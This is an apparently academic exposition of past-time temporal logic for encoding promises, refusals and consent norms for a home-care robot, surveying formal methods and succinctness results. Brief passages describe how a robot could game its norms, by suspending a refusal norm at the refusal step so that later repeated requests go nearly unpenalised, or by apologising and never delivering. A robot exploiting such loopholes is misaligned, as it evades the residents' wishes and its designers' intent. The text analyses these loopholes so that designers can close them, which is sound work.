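| Withdrawn consent | People value being able to correct an automated system | Which words or gestures withdraw it |

Where the experiments give no answer, the designer can still compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. If a refusal never lapses, the robot may stay silent about a camera that the resident would now welcome, but the resident can fix this by bringing it up. If the refusal lapses too early, the resident has to say no again, and may eventually say yes just to be left alone. This favours refusals that don't expire, provided the resident knows how to reopen the matter. For therapy reminders, however, one gentle attempt at encouragement seems defensible if the resident agreed to it beforehand.

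A resident who was promised tea can surely release the robot from that promise. A nurse who forbids tea before a blood test gives the robot a reason not to deliver it, but the resident is still waiting and has not released the robot. If the designer records the nurse's order as a release, the robot has no open promise left to explain or to keep after the test.

None of these studies compares a temporal formula with people's judgments about when a promise or a refusal ends. Researchers could make a basic comparison by telling residents the story of the ten-step trace, pausing after step 4 and again after the invitation at step 6, and asking each time whether the robot may raise the subject of the camera. Answering no and then yes would match (¬invite) S refuse but not O refuse. Telling the story again with a month between the refusal and step 4 would show whether people expect a refusal to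 lapse.

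## Writing promises and refusals as past-time formulas

Suppose the designer of the home-care robot decides that a promise stays open until the robot delivers or the resident releases the robot from it, and that a refusal stands until the resident reopens the matter, however long that takes. Each condition needs only one "since" operator. The right operand is the event that starts the condition, and the left operand states that no event that ends the condition occurs.

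### An open promise

The simplest candidate is O promise, which is true from step 1 to step 9 of the ten-step trace. It is first wrong at step 5, where the robot delivers the tea but the formula stays true. Like O refuse, it never becomes false again, so a robot that relied on it would keep bringing tea indefinitely.

With (¬deliver) S promise, a delivery ends the promise. This formula is true at steps 1 to 4 and at step 9, which is correct, but only because the resident never releases the robot in these ten steps. If the resident had said at step 4 that they no longer wanted tea, the formula would still have been true there. The full definition of an open promise, with ∧ for "and", is:

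(¬deliver ∧ ¬release) S promise

The formula is true at step 4 because the robot promised at step 1 and steps 2 to 4 contain neither a delivery nor a release. The delivery makes the formula false at step 5, and it stays false until the robot promises again at step 9.

The left side must use "and" (∧), even though people say that a promise is open if the robot has "not delivered or been released". The formula ¬deliver ∨ ¬release is false only at a step with both a delivery and a release. With that left side, the whole formula is true from step 1 to step 9, just like O promise.

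A different problem arises when one step lists several events. Suppose that at step 9 the robot says "I'll pass you your glasses" and hands them over before the step ends, so the trace lists both promise and deliver. "Since" checks its left side only at steps after the promise, and there are none yet. The promise therefore counts as open although the robot has kept it, and it stays open until the next delivery or release. The designer can prevent this by repeating the ban on the right:

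(¬deliver ∧ ¬release) S (promise ∧ ¬deliver ∧ ¬release)

*Reasoning about Normative Update*, by Alechina, Dastani and Logan, adds the same kind of condition to its formulas for norms with deadlines. This condition is not always an improvement. If the robot brings the tea at step 5 and promises a biscuit in the same step, the longer formula treats the biscuit as already delivered, while the shorter one correctly leaves that promise open. The right choice depends on the order of events within the step, which the trace does not contain. Logging one event per step is safer, because the two formulas then always agree and the shorter one is enough.

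### A standing refusal

The norm against repeating a refused request uses the formula for a standing refusal, (¬invite) S refuse, to judge each request:

G(ask → ¬Y((¬invite) S refuse))

This means that whenever the robot asks, no refusal was standing one step earlier. The robot complied both times it asked on the trace, because the resident had not refused anything before the request at step 2 and had reopened the matter before the request at step 7. If the robot had also asked at step 4, it would have broken the norm, because the refusal was standing at step 3.

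The formula gives the same verdicts on all ten steps with or without the Y, because each refusal comes one step after the request it answers. The Y matters if the robot logs a whole exchange as one step. Suppose ask and refuse both appear at step 2. Without the Y, the formula reports a breach because a refusal is standing when the robot asks, even though the resident was refusing that same request and the robot has not repeated it. The robot could then be sure of complying only if it never asked a question that the resident might refuse. With the Y, the verdict depends on whether a refusal was standing at step 1, so the first request is not a breach.

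The Y causes another error if the resident says "you can ask me about the camera again" and the robot asks in the same step. The refusal was still in force one step earlier, so the formula reports a breach. Logging one event per step solves this problem too. The designer also has to keep the negation outside the Y, because putting it inside would ban the robot from asking at step 0.

A missing Y can slip past specialists. In Alechina, Dastani and Logan's framework, an obligation comes into force when a condition cond is true, and the agent must bring about φ before a deadline d. A state violates the obligation if this formula is true there:

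d ∧ ¬φ ∧ (((¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (cond ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d)) ∨ cond)

The formula is meant to detect a violation when the deadline has arrived, the agent has not done φ, and the obligation either was already in force or arises now. However, the paper defines "since" inclusively, which requires ¬d to be true at the present step. The "since" part is therefore always false at the deadline, when d is true. If the robot promised at step 1 to deliver tea before lunch, lunch came at step 4, and the tea arrived at step 5, the printed formula would not detect the violation. Putting a Y in front of the "since" part gives the intended result, as does using the strict version of "since", which Alechina and colleagues may have had in mind.

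### Two promises under one name

In a variant of this trace, the robot promises tea at step 1 and a newspaper at step 4, then delivers the newspaper at step 5. The formula for an open promise is true at steps 1 to 4 and false at step 5, although the resident is still waiting for tea. The formula has one truth value for both promises, and any delivery or release makes it false. A resident who says "never mind the newspaper" therefore also cancels the tea.

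Separate event names are enough for a short, fixed list of things to promise. The formula (¬deliverTea ∧ ¬releaseTea) S promiseTea is true from step 1 to the end of the changed trace, and the corresponding formula for the newspaper is true only at step 4. Two promises of tea to the same person still share one name, which may be harmless if one cup satisfies both. Alechina and colleagues' framework has a similar limit, because at most one instance of each norm can carry over from the past. If the variety of promises or people is unlimited, the events themselves must include identifiers.

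### From a condition on the past to a duty for the future

An open promise is a condition, and the norm still has to connect it to what the robot must do. The general pattern is G(condition on the past → duty for the future). For promises, this gives:

G(((¬deliver ∧ ¬release) S promise) → F(deliver ∨ release))

Whenever a promise is open, the robot must eventually deliver or the resident must eventually release it. This makes the earlier mistake about the glasses more serious, because if a promise that the robot kept immediately still counts as open, the robot must deliver again or be released. For complete runs with one event per step, G(promise → F(deliver ∨ release)) is equivalent to this norm, but it has no condition the robot can check to find out whether it owes anything now.

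The refusal norm fits the pattern as G(((¬invite) S refuse) → ¬X ask), where the duty is not to ask at the next step. The position of the negation matters here too, because the trace ends at step 9 with a refusal standing. Since there is no next step, X ¬ask is false there, while ¬X ask is true.

The logician Dov Gabbay described this pattern in the late 1980s as a declarative past combined with an imperative future. A statement about the past can only describe, because the past can't be changed, but a statement about the future can also serve as an instruction to make it true. Specifications in Gabbay's logic, which included "since" and "until", could be rewritten automatically as rules of the form "if A holds in the past, then do B", which a computer could run as a program.

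In 2005, Cranefield applied the pattern to social rules in *A rule language for modelling and monitoring social expectations in multi-agent systems*. The language has past and future versions of "next" and "until", with optional time intervals. Its rules have the form AG⁺(φ → ψ), which means that φ implies ψ at every step from now on, in every possible course of events. When φ matches the present state and the history, a monitoring program adds ψ to a list of current expectations. It then checks which expectations the agents have fulfilled or violated, and carries the undecided ones over to the next step.

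Cranefield's example is a company that sells weekly market reports. If a customer pays within a week of the offer, the company must send a report every week for 52 weeks, or until the customer cancels. The weekly duty itself contains a past operator, because it requires the company to send a report before the week ends if it has not sent one since the week began. Past operators can therefore also help to state a duty, by taking account of what the agent has already done. The left side of a rule may also contain future operators, as in "at some earlier step α was true, and β was true at the step after it". If matching the left side would require information about the future, the program does not apply the rule.

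Cranefield and Winikoff, in *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths*, later gave these ideas a full logical definition. They write a rule as λ → Exp ρ, where λ is about the past and present, ρ is about the future, and Exp marks ρ as something expected, which may not happen. In one example, a customer who has placed an order should not place another before paying for the first:

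order → Exp(X((¬order) U pay))

This rule is close to the refusal norm, with the order in place of the refusal and the payment in place of the invitation. The X operator has the same purpose as Y in the refusal norm. Without X, the order that creates the expectation would also violate that expectation. A designer who adapts the rule to refusals should replace U with the weak until, W, because the customer ought to pay eventually, but the resident never has to reopen the question of the camera.

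A program that simply evaluated the promise norm on this unfinished trace would report a failure, although the robot has had no time to keep its second promise. F(deliver ∨ release) is false at step 9, where the trace ends, so the whole norm is false at every step from 0 to 9. Cranefield and Winikoff address this problem by counting an expectation as fulfilled only when the trace so far is enough to show that its content is true, and as violated only when the trace so far is enough to show that it is false. The expectation from the first promise is therefore undecided at steps 1 to 4 and fulfilled at step 5. The one from the second promise is undecided at step 9, and without a deadline it can never be violated.

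### Kept, released or broken

The formula for an open promise is false if the robot never promised, if it kept its promise, or if the resident released it from the promise. A robot that has to explain itself needs to distinguish these cases. Chopra and Singh's *Custard*, a language for writing norms over the events in a database or log, tracks such differences with a life cycle for each norm. Its compiler turns the norms into database queries.

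In Custard, a commitment to do something if a condition is met can go through five stages. An event creates it. It becomes detached when its condition is met, and expires if the condition can no longer be met. The agent discharges it by doing what it committed to, and violates it if the condition has been met but the agent can no longer do so in time. For example, when a patient signs up with a company that stores health records, the company commits to authorising any third party within a day of the patient allowing that party to see the records. Signing up creates the commitment, the patient's permission detaches it, and the authorisation discharges it.

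An agent violates a prohibition by doing the forbidden thing, and discharges it if the time for doing that thing passes first. Custard also covers authorisations and powers (a power is the ability to change other norms), neither of which anyone can violate. Authorisations can't be violated because Chopra and Singh assume that technical access controls enforce them. A resident's consent to a camera might not fit that assumption, since a faulty robot could fail to act on it.

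Past-time formulas can also distinguish several stages of the robot's promise. In the table, "open" stands for (¬deliver ∧ ¬release) S promise, and each step has one event.

| Stage | Formula | True at steps |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has made a promise | O promise | 1–9 |
| A promise is open | open | 1–4, 9 |
| The robot has kept a promise | O(deliver ∧ Y open) | 5–9 |
| The resident has released the robot | O(release ∧ Y open) | never |

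O promise therefore means that the robot has made a promise, not that a promise is still open. At step 9 the robot has both kept a promise and left one open, which is consistent only because they are different promises. Custard distinguishes them with keys, which are identifiers stored with each event. In the health example, a request for data includes the identifier of the permission that allows it. If each of the robot's deliveries included the identifier of the promise it was meant to keep, delivering the newspaper would discharge only the promise of a newspaper.

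Chopra and Singh prove that once a norm has reached a stage in Custard, no later event can undo this. "Open" can't be such a stage, because a delivery ends it. Conditions that require an event not to occur are harder to handle. If the event must not occur before day 100, it is too early to count the condition as met on day 50, because the event could still occur on day 55. Custard therefore counts the condition as met only when the time window ends. If the window has no end, this never happens, so a promise without a deadline never counts as violated. This agrees with Cranefield and Winikoff's result.

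The same rule complicates cancellations. In the health example, the patient's permission detaches the commitment "except" if the patient revokes the permission, and this exception has no time window. By Chopra and Singh's definitions, the commitment is not detached at any finite time, because the patient could still revoke it later. A designer who treated a release as an exception of this kind would have to give it a time limit. For the robot, it is simpler to let a release end the promise, as a delivery does, and to use the last two formulas in the table to record which one happened.

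### Can temporal logic express a norm?

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, doubts that linear temporal logic (LTL), the future-only logic of X, F, G and U, is suitable for real norms. An agent can violate a norm without making the world inconsistent, and the law sometimes accepts compensation for a violation. To show that this causes trouble, Governatori uses a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law:

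- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Someone who collects it illegally is excused if they destroy it before looking at it.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it. But the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was also illegal, and nothing excuses that. Governatori consulted about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they agreed.

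To formalise the act, let A be the collection of personal information, B its destruction, C a court order and D the collection of medical information. Governatori uses G for prohibitions, so that a ban on A becomes G ¬A. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, usually treats a permission as the absence of a ban. The permission of A is then ¬G ¬A, which is the same as F A. The four resulting formulas are:

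1. If there is no court order, A never happens, or it happens and B happens then or later.
2. C → F A
3. G ¬A → G ¬D
4. F A → F D

In the example, A and D happen at one step, B happens at the next, and C is never true. All four formulas are true at every step, so the organisation appears to have complied. The third formula is meant to ban D whenever A is banned. But doing A is enough to make its left side false before and at the moment of collection, so when the organisation breaks the ban on A, the ban on D does not apply.

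In their reply, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation. "A is permitted" and "A will eventually happen" have completely different meanings. They leave out symbols for "obligatory" and "permitted" and use ordinary LTL to sort the runs into three classes:

- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
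- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

Every run belongs to exactly one class. The organisation's run belongs to the third class, because D happens at a step without a court order. This settles the question about the example. Governatori had already conceded that the paradox rules out only one formalisation.

Governatori had also anticipated this kind of solution and called it useless, because people must work out which runs are legal before they can write the formulas. The objection has some merit. The act makes the rule about medical information depend on a permission, whereas the formula G(¬C → ¬D) mentions only the court order. If parliament created a second way to obtain permission, someone would have to notice that the formula also needs to change. A robot's designer faces the same problem if several norms depend on a standing refusal. A shared definition of that condition reduces the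 work, because the designer then needs only one edit to change what lifts a refusal.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that each side is right about a different question. They first ask whether an LTL formula can both stand for "p is obligatory when q" and be true on exactly the runs that comply with that obligation. Suppose one can, and take a run that complies. The formula is true on that run. Its negation should mean that p is not obligatory when q, which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, and the negation must also be true on the same run, which is a contradiction. The proof uses nothing specific to time, so the obstacle seems to be equating compliance with truth, and it would arise in any logic with ordinary negation.

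Neufeld and colleagues then ask whether a formula can describe the runs that comply without representing the obligation itself. For a single obligation of this kind, G(q → p) is true on exactly those runs. They also give an algorithm that derives such formulas from rules written in a deontic logic, including rules with exceptions. This partly answers Governatori's complaint that people have to do the legal reasoning in advance. The algorithm has to consider every combination of basic facts, so its running time grows exponentially with their number, but it runs only once, before the agent is trained.

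The formulas for promises and refusals belong to this second kind. They define when a norm applies and which step breaks it, but not what "ought" means. A robot with a broken loudspeaker also satisfies the refusal norm, though it is under no obligation. Cranefield and Winikoff accept this openly. They give promises, formal commitments and predictions from experience the same basic logic, and distinguish them by how they arise and what happens after a violation.

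The limitation matters in practice when one duty applies only because the agent has violated another. Neufeld and colleagues tested this in a game where a merchant should avoid dangerous areas but, if in danger, should negotiate with the bandits. With a formula for full compliance, the merchant could not leave home, because every route began with a dangerous area. With a formula for weak compliance, which accepts negotiation as compensation, the best route went through a second dangerous area that the merchant could have avoided. A supervising program that reasoned in deontic logic produced the intended behaviour.

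A designer could make the second mistake with the robot's promises by writing the requirement to apologise for a failed delivery as G(open → F(deliver ∨ release ∨ apologise)). An apology satisfies this formula just as well as delivering the tea does, so the robot could comply by apologising every time and never delivering anything.

More recent work keeps the duties separate. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, write a formula for the violation of each norm and attach a penalty to it. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, use the same method for an agent that plays Pac-Man. They accept that no LTL formula faithfully models an obligation, and trace their approach to a 1958 proposal to represent an obligation by linking the condition that violates it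 to a sanction. For a promise to deliver before lunch, the violation formula is lunch ∧ ((¬deliver ∧ ¬release) S promise). A second formula, with its own penalty, can cover a missing apology, so a robot that apologises for the late tea avoids the second penalty but still incurs the first.

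## What past operators add to formulas about the future

The conditions for an open promise and a standing refusal both use "since", but a designer could write the norms about promises and refusals without it. This is because every formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) with past operators has a future-only LTL formula that is equivalent to it at the first step of a run.

### Removing the past from a formula

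Kamp's theorem (1968) states that "since" and "until" together can express everything about a run that first-order logic can express using "there is a step", "for every step", "earlier than" and the facts at each step. In 1980 Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi showed that the future operators are enough on their own if evaluation starts at the first step. *Automaton-Based Characterisations of First Order Logic over Infinite Trees* (Benerecetti, Della Monica and colleagues, 2026) states this result in terms of "initial equivalence", which means that two formulas are true at step 0 of exactly the same runs.

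Gabbay's separation theorem shows how to find the future-only formula. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) explains that the theorem lets us eliminate the past operators from any formula evaluated only at the start. The method rewrites the formula as a combination of parts, each only about the past, only about the present or only about the future. At step 0, the parts about the past become trivial; for example, a S b is equivalent to b.

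For example, F(invite ∧ O refuse) means that the resident will issue an invitation at a step by which they have refused at least once. The refusal can come before or after the step of evaluation, so the separated formula has two cases:

(O refuse ∧ F invite) ∨ F(refuse ∧ F invite)

At step 0, O refuse is equivalent to refuse, so the second case covers the first. This leaves F(refuse ∧ F invite), which contains no past operator. On the ten-step trace, the original formula and this one are both true at step 0. At step 4 only the original is true, because the refusal that precedes the invitation has already happened.

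The refusal norm, G(ask → ¬Y((¬invite) S refuse)), also has a future-only version:

G(refuse → X((¬ask) W (invite ∧ ¬ask)))

After every refusal, starting at the next step, the robot does not ask until a step at which the resident invites and the robot does not ask. On an infinite run, both versions are false at step 0 exactly when the robot asks at some step after a refusal and there is no invitation at any step in between. The boundary steps need checking separately.

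| What happens | Past-time version | Future-only version |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks at step 0 | No breach | No breach |
| The robot asks and the resident refuses for the first time, in one step | No breach | No breach, because X delays the ban by a step |
| A refusal stands, then the resident invites and the robot asks in one step | Breach | Breach, but only because of "∧ ¬ask" |
| The trace ends with a refusal | No breach | Breach, because X is false at the last step |

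The last row shows a real difference. If the ten-step trace stopped at step 8, the future-only version would report a breach at the moment the resident refused. A weak "next" fixes this because it is true at the last step whatever formula follows it. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) recommends weak operators for finite behaviours for this reason.

It is easy to get such details wrong. De Giacomo and colleagues give two versions of the rule that a passenger must buy a new ticket before each bus ride, which has the same structure as a rule that a robot must get fresh consent before each use of its camera. The past-time version is H(ride → Y((¬ride) S buy)). The future-only version, as printed, is:

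(buy R ride) ∧ G(ride → (buy ∨ X(buy R ¬ride)))

Here a R b ("release") means that b stays true up to and including the first step at which a is true, or forever if there is no such step. The first part therefore requires the passenger to ride at every step until they buy a ticket, and should instead be buy R ¬ride. Even with this correction, a passenger with a valid ticket breaks the rule if the trace ends during the ride, because X requires a next step. A weak "next" solves this too. The past-time version has neither problem.

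### In the middle of a run

Initial equivalence is of limited use once a robot has started work. *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (2014) describes future formulas as those whose truth at any moment depends only on what happens from that moment on. Suppose a second trace is identical to the ten-step trace except that nothing happens at step 3. The two traces are the same from step 4 onwards, so every future-only formula has the same truth value at step 4 on both. But (¬invite) S refuse is true at step 4 on the first trace and false on the second. Therefore, no future-only formula can mean "a refusal stands" at every step.

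The two versions of the refusal norm can also differ in truth value when evaluated from the middle of a run. Suppose the robot had asked at step 5 as well, and an inspector evaluated the norm from step 4 onwards. The past-time version would be false, but the future-only version would be true because the refusal that made the request wrong happened before step 4.

Software can still use a future-only formula mid-run if it tracks what remains to be satisfied. After the refusal at step 3, the remainder includes (¬ask) W (invite ∧ ¬ask). This remainder differs between the two traces, although the original formula is the same for both.

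Lidell and Piterman extend this technique to formulas with past operators. Their rewriting function takes a formula and the events of one step, and returns a formula for the rest of the run. When the resident refuses, the function replaces the "since" in (¬invite) S refuse with a weak "since", which is also true if there has been no invitation from step 4, where the rest of the run begins, up to the current step. Like the original, the weak formula is true at steps 4 and 5 and false at step 6, where the resident issues the invitation. After the invitation, the function restores the ordinary "since", so the choice between the two operators is enough to record whether the refusal stands.

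A designer whose software accepts only future operators can also add a new symbol. For infinite runs, this formula defines "stands" as the condition that a refusal is standing:

(stands ↔ refuse) ∧ G(X stands ↔ (X refuse ∨ (stands ∧ ¬X invite)))

The refusal norm is then G(stands → ¬X ask). *Automated Reasoning in Temporal DL-Lite* (2020) uses a translation with extra symbols because many off-the-shelf reasoning programs cannot handle past operators. The translated formula is longer by only a constant factor. It is satisfiable exactly when the original is, but the two are not equivalent because the translation contains symbols that the original lacks. In the refusal norm, the new symbol is the flag hasRefused, which is added along with its definition. Future-only logic can therefore express a standing refusal in mid-run if something outside the robot's original list of events records it.

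The expressiveness result holds for single runs with discrete steps. When time is continuous, however, past operators do add expressive power to a logic with numerical time limits, according to *Modeling Time in Computing*.

Past operators also add expressive power to computation tree logic (CTL), which describes a tree of possible continuations. In CTL, every future operator must directly follow a path quantifier, either "on some path" or "on every path". Benerecetti and colleagues use an example from Laroussinie and Schnoebelen that CTL cannot express without past operators. A version for the robot might be: "there is a possible course of events in which the robot eventually docks, and at every step before that, it is either idle or carries the tea until it delivers it." In CTL, the "until" about the tea needs its own path quantifier, so it could refer to a different course of events from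 the one in which the robot docks. Past operators avoid this problem because each moment in the tree has only one past. The richer logic CTL* lifts the restriction on path quantifiers, and there past operators again add no expressive power at the start of the run.

### Treating like cases alike

The two versions of the refusal norm are about equally long. For other norms, removing the past operators makes the formula enormously longer.

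Imagine a robot at the entrance of the care home that sees one visitor per step and decides whether to admit them. It must treat every visitor who matches the first one in certain respects as it treated the first. Suppose there are two yes/no features, having a badge and carrying a parcel. Let "first" stand for ¬Y true, which is true only at step 0. The norm is then:

G(((badge ↔ O(first ∧ badge)) ∧ (parcel ↔ O(first ∧ parcel))) → (admit ↔ O(first ∧ admit)))

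O(first ∧ badge) means that the first visitor had a badge. Each additional feature adds one such comparison, so the formula grows linearly with the number of features, n.

A future-only formula cannot refer back to the first visitor from a later step. It has to list every kind of first visitor in advance and say what follows for each. One of the cases is:

(badge ∧ ¬parcel ∧ admit) → G((badge ∧ ¬parcel) → admit)

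A matching case covers a first visitor of this kind whom the robot turned away. Two features give four kinds of visitor, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. MPRI's *TD 5* (2012), an exercise sheet from a verification course, writes out this long formula and guides students through a proof that no future-only formula can be much shorter.

The proof starts from a future-only formula of size m that expresses the norm. Its truth depends only on the present and later steps, so putting a G in front applies the norm with each visitor in turn as the "first". The new formula, of size m + 1, means that the robot treats any two matching visitors alike. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the run step by step. Once every kind of visitor has come by, an automaton for this stronger norm needs a different state for each way the robot may have treated them. With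 n features there are 2ⁿ kinds of visitor, each admitted or turned away, which makes 2^(2ⁿ) states. Every future-only formula of size m + 1 has an automaton with at most 2^(m+1) states, so m + 1 must be at least 2ⁿ. For ten features, the original future-only formula therefore has size at least 1,023.

The argument does not apply to the past-time version. Putting another G in front of it does not change its meaning, because "first" still refers to step 0.

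Nicolas Markey used this kind of property in 2003 to prove that LTL with past can be exponentially more succinct than LTL without it. *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) describes the property in words as above, but its formula has ↔ in place of the main →. A robot that followed the printed formula would also have to give the opposite treatment to every visitor who differed from the first. If it admitted a first visitor with a badge and no parcel, it would have to turn away a later visitor with a badge and a parcel.

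Past operators help a designer this much only with norms that compare the present with details of an earlier moment, such as norms of precedent or equal treatment. Norms about promises and refusals only require knowing whether certain events have occurred and in what order.

### Gaps in both directions

A finite trace, such as a robot's log of one day, has a first and a last step, so one can evaluate a past-time formula at the last step and a future-only formula at the first. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the two kinds of formula have the same expressive power when evaluated this way. Artale and colleagues show that either kind can be exponentially shorter than the other.

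Past-time formulas have the advantage for "some later visitor matched the first one on every feature", while future-only formulas have it for the reverse, "some earlier visitor matched the last one". Reading a trace backwards turns each property into the other and swaps Y with X and S with U, so a proof for one direction also proves the other.

The second property, which matters when writing norms for a robot, is that past operators make it easy to refer to a fixed point in the past, but not to compare the present with every point in the past. Suppose the robot has to work out whether the present visitor resembles an earlier one. Inside the operator O, the formula is evaluated at an earlier step, where it can no longer refer to the present visitor. A past-time formula therefore has to list all the kinds of visitor, as the future-only formula did for the norm about the first visitor.

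For prohibitions, the most relevant comparison is between future-only formulas and formulas of the form "always (past-time formula)", which the refusal norm uses. On infinite runs, this form can express every safety property that LTL can, so a designer loses no expressive power by using it for prohibitions. In *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*, the journal version of the earlier paper, Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2024) confirm that it can also be exponentially shorter than the standard future-only form for safety properties.

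Whether the future-only form can ever be exponentially shorter was still open in that version. The 2023 paper conjectures that it can, based on a related property in which, from some step on, each of n facts stays true until its own ending event. For example, each resident's lamp might stay lit until that resident comes home. A future-only formula needs one "until" per resident. The obvious past-time formula, read backward from the end, lists every order in which the residents could have come home, which makes 3,628,800 orders for ten residents.

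The journal version also shows why being able to identify the first step matters. Some formulas consist of an F followed by a past-time formula that contains only Y and O and applies "not" only to single facts. If such a formula is true of a run, it stays true when steps are added to the beginning. It therefore cannot express even "the robot gave a greeting at the first step", which a future-only formula can express trivially. Adding the weak version of Y makes this expressible, because the weak yesterday of a contradiction is true only at step 0. A norm editor for care staff that offered only "once" and "yesterday", with no way to negate them, would have the same limitation.

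The best method that De Giacomo and colleagues found for converting between future-only and past-time formulas is triply exponential in the worst case, in both directions. To turn a future-only formula into a past-time one, it builds a nondeterministic automaton, makes it deterministic, and then reads a past-time formula off the result. Each stage can cause exponential growth. The gaps that Artale and colleagues found imply that any method must be at least exponential, so the best possible method could be anywhere from exponential to triply exponential. A designer should therefore write each norm directly in the form that suits it.

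### The size of the automaton

Many tools for planning and checking turn a formula into a deterministic automaton, in which each state and input lead to exactly one next state. De Giacomo and colleagues show that for a past-time formula, the number of states is at most exponential in the formula's size. For a future-only formula on finite traces, the number can be doubly exponential.

The difference arises because the automaton reads events from past to future. The truth of a past-time formula at one step depends only on the events of that step and on which parts of the formula were true one step earlier. If the formula has m parts, the automaton has to distinguish at most 2^m combinations. A future-only formula may have several ways of coming true, each with its own set of requirements still to be met. A deterministic automaton has to track all of these sets at once, so each of its states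 corresponds to a set of sets of requirements, and there can be 2^(2^m) such states. For a formula with five parts, the two bounds are 32 and more than four billion.

The choice between past and future operators affects how long a robot takes to plan. If its actions can have several outcomes, the worst-case planning time is exponential in the size of a past-time goal and doubly exponential in the size of a future-only goal. If every action has a predictable outcome, past-time goals lose this advantage because the planner can work with a nondeterministic automaton.

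Artale and colleagues work out the consequences for a related problem, deciding whether a robot has a strategy that guarantees a property whatever the people around it do. When the property "some later visitor matched the first one" is written as a past-time formula, this takes exponential time in the worst case. With a future-only formula it takes triply exponential time, because the formula is exponentially long and the algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the formula's length. For the mirror-image property, both kinds of formula take doubly exponential time.

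These bounds are not very informative about promises and refusals, because two formulas that are true of the same traces have the same smallest deterministic automaton, whichever operators they contain. The smallest automaton for the refusal norm has three states: no refusal stands, a refusal stands, and the robot has broken the norm. The advantage of past-time formulas is that a short one is guaranteed not to lead to an automaton of doubly exponential size.

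Some norms, such as the norm for promises, need both past and future operators. Lidell and Piterman translate such mixed formulas on infinite runs into two kinds of automaton. The first makes only finitely many nondeterministic choices on any run it accepts, so it is suitable for checking systems with random behaviour. The second is fully deterministic, so tools can use it to construct a strategy.

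Earlier methods went through an intermediate nondeterministic automaton. The new translations build states only as needed and never have to revise earlier ones. The number of states is at most doubly exponential in the size of the formula, which is the best possible in general. Lidell and Piterman have not yet implemented the translations and leave open whether shorter formulas will make up for the extra work of handling past operators in practice.

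### Robot norms without past operators

Researchers have built norm-following agents with future operators alone. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms. Each has a weight that represents its importance:

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
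| Do not let people get injured | G(human(x) → ¬injured(x)) | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | G(human(h) → (¬talk U ¬talking(h))) | 5 |

At each step, the robot can suspend a norm for a penalty equal to the norm's weight, and penalties at later steps count slightly less. In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor and the person who might step on it is on the phone. Ignoring the glass would add a penalty of at least 5,001, because the person might get injured. Vacuuming it up would add 200, because it would damage the robot. Interrupting the call to warn the person and then leaving the glass there would add about 104, so the robot interrupts.

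This is good evidence that weighted temporal formulas can settle conflicts between norms, but none of the four norms depends on history. The fourth uses "until", but the G applies it afresh at every step, so the norm requires the robot only to be silent at each step when the person is speaking. The "until" also unintentionally requires the person to stop talking eventually. A weak until would remove that requirement and make the norm equivalent to a static rule.

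If the future-only refusal norm were added to this system, the robot could leave a refusal unrecorded. The system turns each norm into an automaton, and the state of this norm's automaton would record whether a refusal stands. When the robot suspends a norm, the automaton ignores that step and stays in the same state. The robot can also decide afterwards which past steps to count as suspended, and it chooses the combination with the lowest total penalty.

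Suppose the refusal norm has weight 5 and the robot asks four times after one refusal. Suspending the norm at each request would incur a total penalty of about 20. Suspending it only at the step where the resident refused would incur a penalty of about 5, because the automaton would never register the refusal. Improper requests after the first would therefore add almost no penalty.

Writing the same norm with "since" would not help on its own, because the automaton would be the same. The designer would also have to compute Y((¬invite) S refuse) separately, using the actual trace, and add it to the robot's state as a fact called "stood". The norm would then be G ¬(ask ∧ stood). Suspending this norm at the refusal would not change the fact, so each of the four requests would incur a penalty of about 5.

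A later system already records history in this way. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, describe a shopping robot with a rule against shoplifting:

G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

The logic has only future operators, but bought(o) is true if the robot has previously bought object o, so it serves as a flag for O buy(o). Like hasRefused, the flag does not show what would clear it. If the robot could return goods, the formula (¬return(o)) S buy(o) would make explicit that returning o clears the flag.

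The robot can explain its rules and choices in English. When asked what rules it follows, it answers that it must not leave the store while holding anything "which I have not bought". The perfect tense expresses what the operator "once" would express, but the designer supplies the phrase "I have bought" along with the flag, and the program does not derive it from a temporal operator.

Eighty-nine people read dialogues with this robot or with one of two simpler versions. One gave only vague reasons, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. The other inserted almost literal readings of the formulas into its answers. People found the full explanations easier to understand than either alternative and felt they better understood how the robot made decisions. They also trusted the robot more than the version that recited formulas, but the difference in trust from the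 vague version was not quite statistically significant. Readable formulas are therefore not enough for the people a robot deals with, who need explanations in ordinary sentences.

The program that writes these sentences can handle only rules that begin with a single G or F and contain no other temporal operators. Both versions of the refusal norm have further operators inside the G, so the program cannot handle them. It can handle G ¬(ask ∧ stood), where a past-time formula defines "stood", if the designer supplies a phrase that explains "stood" to the resident, such as "you had refused and not reopened the matter".

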